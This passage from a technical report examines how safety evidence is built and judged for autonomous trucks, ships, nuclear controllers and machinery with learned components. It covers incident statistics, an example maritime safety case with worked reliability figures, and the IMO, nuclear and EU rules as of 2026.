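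For Jimblebar, two published comparisons give very different results. The review reports that the mine's rate of haul truck incidents fell by more than 90%, from 590 to 51 per million hours, between the 2014 and 2018 financial years, while it changed over to driverless trucks. *From truck driver awareness to obstacle detection* (Pascoe, McGough and Jansz, 2022) covers the same years at a Western Australian mine, apparently Jimblebar. It gives averages of 968 incidents per million hours for manual trucks and 866 for driverless ones, a difference of about 10%. If those averages give each year equal weight, a bad first year with few driverless hours could raise the driverless figure considerably. The two comparisons may also count different incidents. Until someone reconciles them, neither is a safe basis for predicting the rate at another mine.

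Incident counts can miss events that were filed under another category. When Pascoe and colleagues first searched the mine's database for health and safety incidents, they could not find some truck incidents they knew about. Staff had filed many of the incidents involving driverless trucks under financial loss, presumably because nobody had been in the cab. Comparing only the safety entries would have made automation look better than it was.

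Differences in what gets recorded can also make manual trucks look safer by comparison. In January 2018, a driver failed to give way and passed less than 10 m from an autonomous truck, which had braked for him. He did not report it, and the mine learned of it only from the truck's recorded data. If a person had been driving the truck, the near miss might have gone unrecorded. Haight and Burgess-Limerick suspect that the driver trusted the truck to stop. If so, a good safety record can create a danger, because people start to rely on the trucks, and a truck that brakes reliably on a dry road may slide on a wet one.

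Anyone using accident records also has to check whether the autonomous system was driving. A haul truck fitted with autonomous technology destroyed a service vehicle at a Rio Tinto site in Western Australia, but it was in manual mode and outside the autonomous zone at the time, according to AMSJ's *Haul truck runs over light vehicle*. The date of an incident can also be disputed. Mining Weekly's *Escondida mine union warns of self-driving truck accidents* (2025) reports that the union at the Escondida copper mine in Chile said an autonomous truck had hit a shovel on 25 August 2025 and another had overturned a week earlier. BHP replied that one of the incidents had happened in March and that the other had put nobody at risk and was still under investigation.

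Haight and Burgess-Limerick searched 91,957 incidents from US mines between 2010 and 2020 and found none that involved automated mining equipment. This could be because the equipment was safe or because little of it was in use, and we can't tell which without knowing how many hours it worked in those mines.

The rates also depend on much human work. *From truck driver to systems engineer* (2023) reports interviews with 25 employees at a Western Australian mine about the tasks that driverless trucks leave to people and the local adaptations they make. At Jimblebar, those tasks included using the control system from a light vehicle to lock closed areas, and when someone forgot, the trucks drove in. A mine that buys the same trucks without training people in these routines should not expect the same incident rate.

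## Safety cases and what regulators accept

Each kind of safety evidence relies on another kind. A simulated failure rate is credible only if the simulator has been validated, and a record of safe voyages is evidence only for the software used on those voyages. A safety case records these dependencies so that an assessor can see which evidence supports which claim and where the argument is weak.

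### A short safety case for the ship

Suppose a company wants to use a collision-avoidance system on a 100 m cargo ship that sails one coastal route. The top claim might be that the installed version of the system lets the ship pass dangerously close to another vessel in fewer than one encounter in 10,000 on this route, in waves up to 2.5 m and visibility of at least one nautical mile. Without those limits, the claim would cover conditions that nobody has tested. The company then divides the top claim into smaller claims that it can support separately.

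| Sub-claim | Evidence | Assumption | Open doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. The system detects other vessels in time | Recorded approaches on the route, labelled by people outside the development team | The recordings cover all seasons fairly | Two radar echoes may merge near the harbour |
| 2. With correct tracks, it chooses a safe manoeuvre | Random simulated encounters and an automated failure search | Other ships behave as they did in recorded traffic | Crews may react differently to a ship without a person steering |
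| 3. The ship responds as it does in simulation | Turning and stopping trials | Load and hull condition stay within the tested range | There were few trials in waves above 1.5 m |
| 4. When conditions exceed the limits, the system notices and an officer takes over in time | Sensor tests and timed handover drills | An officer is awake and on the bridge | Handover may take longer at night |
| 5. The installed version is the tested one | Version records and checks on board | Suppliers report every change | A supplier may update the radar without notice |

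The first three sub-claims share the permitted failures. The company might allow 4 failures per 100,000 encounters for detection, 4 for decisions and 2 for the ship's response, which add up to one in 10,000. Dividing the target makes each test longer. Showing with 95% confidence that a failure rate is below 4 in 100,000 takes about 75,000 failure-free encounters, compared with 30,000 for the whole claim. Each of the three results also has up to a 5% chance of being too optimistic, so the chance that at least one is could be as high as 15%. The division is still worthwhile because the company can test detection on recordings and test decisions in a fast simulator, without waiting for 75,000 real encounters.

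To support the third sub-claim, engineers would measure how far the simulator's predictions differ from turning trials and add that error to the passing distance the simulated ship must keep, because running 150,000 trials would be impractical.

The company can answer a doubt with new evidence, such as more trials in high waves, or narrow the claim until the doubt no longer applies, for example by lowering the wave limit to 1.5 m. An empty column of doubts should worry an assessor, because the people who write a safety case usually want the system approved and may look only for evidence in its favour. Charles Haddon-Cave's *The Nimrod Review* (2009) found this problem in the safety case for a British military aircraft that caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006, killing all 14 people on board. The writers had assumed that an aircraft type with 30 years of service was safe anyway, and they missed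 the design faults that led to the fire.

### Two tests that share a simulator

The evidence for the second sub-claim comes from random encounters and a failure search. If both ran in the same simulator, the failure search adds much less evidence than it seems to.

Suppose the assessor starts with a 20% suspicion that the ship is unsafe. An unsafe ship has a 10% chance of passing either test, and a safe ship always passes both. After one pass, the probability that the ship is unsafe is

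0.2 × 0.1 / (0.2 × 0.1 + 0.8) ≈ 2.4%.

If the tests were independent, an unsafe ship would pass both only 1% of the time, and a ship that passed both would have about a 0.25% chance of being unsafe.

Now suppose that most false passes have one cause. For 8% of unsafe ships, the simulated hull turns more easily than the real one, which hides the danger from both tests. The remaining false passes come from bad luck in each test separately. An unsafe ship then passes both tests about 8.04% of the time, and two passes leave a probability of

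0.2 × 0.0804 / (0.2 × 0.0804 + 0.8) ≈ 2.0%.

The second test reduced the suspicion only from 2.4% to 2.0%. A sea trial that catches 90% of such hull errors would cut it to about 0.2%, even if the trial involved no other ships. A company with money for one more test should therefore look for the assumption that its existing tests share. In the example it is the hull model, but it could also be a list of scenarios, a grading program or a set of training images.

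### Arguing for the learned component

A safety case for conventional software can refer to a specification and a development process. For a learned component, the argument also has to include the data. Researchers at the University of York published a method for this in 2021, *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems* (AMLAS). It has six stages, and each one produces part of the safety case. For the ship's vessel detector they would look like this:

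1. **Scope.** Engineers state what the whole ship needs from the detector, for example that it reports every vessel longer than 7 m before it comes within a mile.
2. **Requirements.** They turn this into something they can measure, such as a maximum miss rate, and list the rain, glare and rolling in which it must hold.
3. **Data.** They show that the images are relevant to the route, cover the required conditions, have accurate labels and contain enough of the rare cases.
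4. **Learning.** They record how they chose and trained the model, and check it against data kept aside during development.
5. **Verification.** People who did not develop the model test it on data that the developers have never seen.
6. **Deployment.** Engineers connect the detector to the ship, test it there, and decide how the ship will notice and survive its errors.

AMLAS requires developers to connect a score to a hazard. A 99% detection rate on test images is weak evidence of safety until they show which ships the system missed and whether it detects them a few seconds later. But AMLAS does not set a pass mark, and it takes the ship's own safety requirements as given. If the first stage leaves out kayaks, developers may complete the other five stages carefully and still never test for them. The method was also written for models trained on labelled examples before use, so a controller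 that learned by trial and error, like the one in the Yokkaichi plant, needs additional safety arguments.

DNV's recommended practice DNV-RP-0671, *Assurance of AI-enabled systems* (2023), starts from the complete system. Developers identify who could be affected and what the system must achieve, state claims about the system, and collect evidence for them throughout its life. An assessor could use DNV's practice for the ship and AMLAS for its detector, linking the two through sub-claim 1. Neither document makes weak evidence stronger, and a well-organised safety case can still contain only 300 test encounters.

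### What a change invalidates

After a change, the safety case shows which evidence needs repeating, provided that each item names the version and conditions it applies to. For the ship, a reasonable starting point would be:

| Change | Evidence to repeat | Evidence that may remain valid |
|---|---|---|
| Retrained detector | Detection tests, uncertainty calibration, failure-free operating record | Hull trials, decision tests that used correct tracks |
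| New camera or radar | The same, plus simulated sensor models, delays and checks for shared failures | Hull trials, rules for grading encounters |
| Updated manoeuvre planner | Simulated encounters and a new failure search | Detection tests, if the update leaves the detector's inputs and timing alone |
| New propeller or heavier load | Hull trials, simulator validation, encounters with small margins | Detection tests, unless the sensors have moved |
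| New route | Traffic model, detection tests, operational design domain | Hull trials within the same depth, wave and load limits |

Engineers always have to support the last column with an argument. For example, a faster detector might report ships in a different order, and a planner that handles one ship at a time could then turn its own ship the other way. Engineers can look for such effects by running the old and new versions on the same encounters and examining every difference. This takes much less work than starting again, but it covers only those encounters and can't restore the failure-free record.

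### Ships: a voluntary code until the 2030s

In May 2026 the International Maritime Organization (IMO), the United Nations agency for shipping, adopted the first worldwide code for autonomous ships. IMO's *International Code of Safety for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships (MASS Code)* (2026) took effect on 1 July 2026, and governments may choose whether to apply it. A system counts as autonomous if, under specified conditions, it determines its actions without human intervention. This definition applies equally to learned and conventional software.

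The Code applies to cargo ships covered by the first chapter of SOLAS, the main convention on safety at sea. The US Coast Guard's *Adoption of the International Code for the Safety of Maritime Autonomous Surface* (2026) explains that these are ships of 500 gross tonnage or more. The chapter normally covers only international voyages. The Code therefore does not cover the Japanese ferry Olympia Dream Seto, because it carries passengers, or the container ship Genbu, because it sails between Japanese ports, unless Japan decides to apply the Code to them.

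A ship needs an operational envelope that describes what it can do as a whole, and each autonomous system needs its own operational design domain within that envelope. If fog makes the cameras unusable, the camera system has left its domain, but the ship is only in a degraded state as long as radar and a lower speed keep it within its envelope. If the radar then fails too, the ship has to enter a fallback state that its designers defined and tested beforehand. Contingency plans cover anything worse.

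Each system should also detect whether it is still within its domain. This is practical for limits such as wind speed and wave height, but much harder if the real limit is how closely conditions resemble the training data. For example, the vessel-state detector that Isaku and colleagues tested gave false alarms in up to 35% of cases for some faults.

**Risk assessment.** Assessors must consider both single failures and foreseeable events that affect several systems at once. Protection should consist mainly of independent layers, with more of them where the risk is higher. The Code refers to IEC 61508 and STPA (the hazard analysis that looks for unsafe orders) as possible methods, but it sets no failure rate. The ship must be as safe as people expect a conventional ship to be, and the company agrees the detailed criteria with the flag state, the country where the ship is registered. The one-in-10,000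 limit in the invented safety case would be part of that agreement. Choosing such a limit is hard because nobody has a good count of how often conventional crews pass dangerously close to other ships.

**Testing.** The company submits a test plan that includes unexpected inputs, faults, bad timing and fallback states. The Code recommends simulations or model tests before full-scale trials, and says that simulation should not replace them. This is sensible, although two months at sea without a failure, at ten encounters a day, would support an upper bound of only one in 200 on the failure rate per encounter. The trials are more useful for checking the simulator and exposing faults in wiring, sensors and procedures. While it completes these trials, a ship may start operating on a provisional certificate, with extra protection, in an area and for a period that the flag state specifies.

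A human master is responsible for the ship in every mode of operation and must have the means to intervene. The master may work from a remote centre if nobody is on board. Several masters may take turns during a voyage, but only one can be responsible at a time. The override has to be simple, immediate and independent of the system it controls, and people need "ample time" and enough information to take over.

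In *A new International Code of Safety for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships*, Friedman (2026) sees a contradiction in a draft of the Code. If people must always be able to take over, she questions whether any function can be fully autonomous in practice. A system can act without a person while a person stands ready, but whether this works on a ship depends on how long a handover takes. The safety case should therefore use handover times measured in drills, including unannounced ones.

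### When the ship code becomes mandatory

IMO plans to develop the mandatory version of its framework in 2028, adopt it by 1 July 2030 and bring it into force on 1 January 2032, according to IMO's *New international framework will regulate ships operating with little or no human* (2026). A source that gives 2030 as the date for the mandatory version is probably referring to adoption. Shipowners would have to comply from 2032.

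DNV's *IMO MSC 111* (2026) describes 2032 as the earliest date and reports that the committee may have to reconsider the timetable. Until then, governments and companies will collect data from ships that use the voluntary version, but IMO can adopt the mandatory version before this phase is complete. The next decision, how to organise the phase, is on the programme for the committee meeting that IMO's *112th session of the Maritime Safety Committee* (2026) schedules for 14 to 18 December 2026.

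Under the Code, ships should store records for at least 30 days, in enough detail to reconstruct automated decisions. That is enough to investigate a collision, but estimating a failure rate requires years of records covering every encounter, takeover and software version. If operators delete the records from uneventful months, the mandatory code will be based on accident reports without a count of the encounters that went well.

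### Software updates under the Code

The Code's provisions on changes are scattered. In *Comments of substance on document MSC 111/5/6* (2026), IACS, the association of ship classification societies, found references to software in the draft's definition of validation, its survey rules, and its chapters on risk assessment and operations.

Under the adopted text, major modifications to autonomous systems lead to an additional survey. Examples include updates that may affect the "compatibility, security and stability" of software. After any software change, the company should also re-evaluate its concept of operations, the document that describes how it will use the ship. It has to repeat the affected part of the risk assessment only if the change alters that concept.

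Retraining a detector could fall outside the listed examples of a major modification, even if the new version misses a kind of fishing boat that the old one found. The new version could be compatible, secure and stable, and the ship's described use would not have changed. A flag state can still treat retraining as a major modification, because the examples are not a complete list. It would help if the company and the flag state agreed on this, and on the tests that each retrained version must pass, before the first certificate is issued.

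### Nuclear plants: consequence and autonomy

Nuclear regulators have addressed AI more explicitly, but in a less binding form. In 2024, the Canadian Nuclear Safety Commission, the UK Office for Nuclear Regulation and the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission published *Considerations for Developing Artificial Intelligence Systems in Nuclear Applications*, which sorts uses of AI by how serious a failure could be and how independently the AI acts. The paper sets no requirements and is not official guidance, and one country's acceptance of a use does not bind the other two.

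| Effect of a failure | People can check the output before using it | Little or no time for people to check |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal | More freedom to use AI | Developers need to maintain the model and watch for declining performance |
| Could seriously affect safety or security | Thorough checking needed, for example when AI helps to design or maintain a safety system | The AI has to work, or a more robust system has to contain its failure |

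More autonomy makes a safety case harder to make, mainly because it leaves people less time to check the AI's output. An engineer can spend a month checking an AI-generated maintenance plan, but nobody can check a new boron injection every minute. A serious failure in the maintenance plan might still go unnoticed, so the three regulators also ask for robust checking there, and warn that the same faulty AI could affect several plants.

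An AI use that appears to have little effect on safety can move to a more serious category. In the regulators' example, an AI system analyses turbine maintenance data and recommends less maintenance. The turbines then trip more often. Each trip can shut down the reactor, so the protection system has to act more often than its designers intended.

A load-following controller could have the same effect. In the ordinary simulations by Beja-Battais and colleagues, the best network acting alone broke the power-tilt limit in 2.6% of 48-hour runs. If a plant ran like this all year and each violation caused a shutdown, the protection system would shut it down about five times. With the safety filter, the same network broke the limit in 0.1% of runs, or about once every five and a half years. An operator would have good reason to reject the unfiltered network even if the protection system worked perfectly.

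The three regulators write that no method exists to quantify the failure probability of an AI component. This is fair for the targets that reactor protection needs, such as the one failure in 10⁷ demands at Sizewell B, and for networks that change or whose inputs drift away from the test conditions. It is too strong if it includes modest targets for a fixed network. Testers can treat such a network as a black box, and 299 independent, representative demands without a failure support an upper bound of one in 100 on its failure probability, as they would for any software.

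Since testing can't reach such targets, the regulators expect the systems around the AI to provide the required reliability. Conventional systems could limit its inputs and outputs, and separate layers could act if it fails. The regulators also prefer the simplest technology that does the job. In load-following, an injection that is safe at noon may be dangerous at six, depending on the xenon level. A fixed limit on injections would be simple but would therefore have to be very tight. The filter allows more freedom, but an assessor then has to trust its reactor simulation. The simplest independent layer is still a trip that responds to the measured power.

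The regulators see some uses where AI failures may be acceptable. For example, a robot could take over work in a glove box (a sealed cabinet for handling radioactive material), and the lower radiation dose to workers may far outweigh a small risk that the robot damages the cabinet. The regulators don't expect AI standards specific to nuclear plants in the near future, so developers have to start from existing standards and explain how they deal with the gaps. In October 2024, the US regulator published a review by Southwest Research Institute of such gaps in its own rules and guides. Any binding requirements would have to go through each country's normal process.

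### Machinery: a legal route for learned safety components

EU law expressly permits a learned component to perform a safety function. The Machinery Regulation of 2023, which replaces a 2006 directive and applies from 20 January 2027, covers safety components "with fully or partially self-evolving behaviour using machine learning approaches", whether sold separately or built into a machine. An independent body must assess these components before sale, whereas manufacturers can assess most other machinery themselves.

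The orchard machine's person detector would be a likely candidate, because it uses machine learning and triggers the emergency stop. But its network may never change after sale, and the regulation does not define "self-evolving", so a manufacturer could argue that a frozen network does not evolve. That argument is weak on safety grounds, because training produces behaviour that nobody specified, whether it happens before or after sale. A manufacturer who relies on it may also have to withdraw the machine if the authorities disagree.

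The regulation requires that a machine's control system not let it act outside its defined task and movement space, and that people be able to correct the machine at all times. Learning must not change the safety functions beyond limits that the manufacturer set in the risk assessment. Records of the software's safety-related decisions must be kept for a year, and records of safety software versions for five years after each upload. An investigator could use these records to find out which network was running when a machine hit someone.

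An owner may take on the manufacturer's legal duties by changing the machine in a way the manufacturer did not foresee, if the change creates a new hazard or increases a risk and the machine then needs new protection. Software changes can count. A farm that retrains the detector on its own images to avoid needless stops could become responsible for assessing the whole machine.

The EU's AI Act of 2024 overlaps with the Machinery Regulation. As adopted, the Act treats AI as high-risk if it is a safety component of a product that needs independent assessment under certain product laws, including machinery law. The 2026 amendment known as the Digital Omnibus postponed the high-risk duties for AI in such products to August 2028. Manufacturers of learned safety components therefore have to work mainly from the Machinery Regulation for at least the first year and a half that it applies.

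Neither law gives a method for showing that a detector is reliable enough. Both leave that to standards, which are not finished. The draft third edition of IEC 61508 relies on ISO/IEC TS 22440 to cover some learned software. TS 22440 has separate parts for requirements, guidance and examples. Until both documents are available, manufacturers and assessors have to agree on the evidence case by case, and two assessors may reach different decisions about the same detector.

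Cybersecurity agencies from the United States, Australia and several other countries also issued *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* in December 2025, for operators of power stations, waterworks and similar plants. It recommends human oversight and ways to fail safely, and advises against leaving safety decisions to AI such as large language models. The guidance is useful for procurement and protecting a plant against attack, but it has no approval procedure, and following it does not show that a safety function works.

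### May a learned component perform the safety function itself?

None of the three sectors bans it outright, but in practice they give different answers.

| Sector | Position in late 2026 | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Ships | Possible under a voluntary code that treats learned and conventional software alike | No agreed failure rate, and no simple safe state in traffic |
| Nuclear plants | Very hard to justify where failure could be serious | No accepted way to show the required reliability |
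| Machinery in the EU | Legal from January 2027 after independent assessment | Unfinished standards for judging the evidence |

The first argument for keeping learned components outside the safety function is that simple devices are easier to test. A pressure switch or a contact bumper has few ways to fail, and engineers can examine each of them. Retraining the controller doesn't change these devices, so developers can improve it without repeating their safety assessment. If the learned component performs the safety function, every new version needs another assessment, and an operator may postpone a useful correction because approval costs too much.

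The safety function has to be actually separate from the learned component, though. If a factory robot's stop controller depends on a learned estimate of where people are, the safety function fails when that estimate does, even if a diagram shows the learned component outside it.

The case for admitting learned components is strongest where no simple sensor can recognise the danger. Suppose the orchard machine has a bumper that can be pushed in by 30 cm before the rigid frame reaches a person. With a deceleration of 2 m/s², the machine can stop within that distance only from

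√(2 × 2 × 0.3) ≈ 1.1 m/s.

At 2 m/s the machine needs 1 m to stop, so a sensor has to detect a person before contact. A lidar that stops the machine for any object would also stop it for every low branch, and workers tend to switch off protection that constantly interrupts their work. A learned detector can tell people from branches. If the only alternative to a detector that misses one person in 1,000 is no detection at all, a rule that excludes the detector makes the orchard more dangerous.

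That comparison holds only if the owner doesn't use the detector as a reason to drive faster. At 1.1 m/s, the bumper still protects a person the detector misses, but at 2 m/s it can't stop the machine in time, so the safety claim depends entirely on the detector. The manufacturer could install the detector at the lower speed without relying on it in the safety case, and record its misses and false alarms. An application for the higher speed would then need enough independent encounters to support the required limit, with that version of the detector and in the light, dust and weather where the machine will work.
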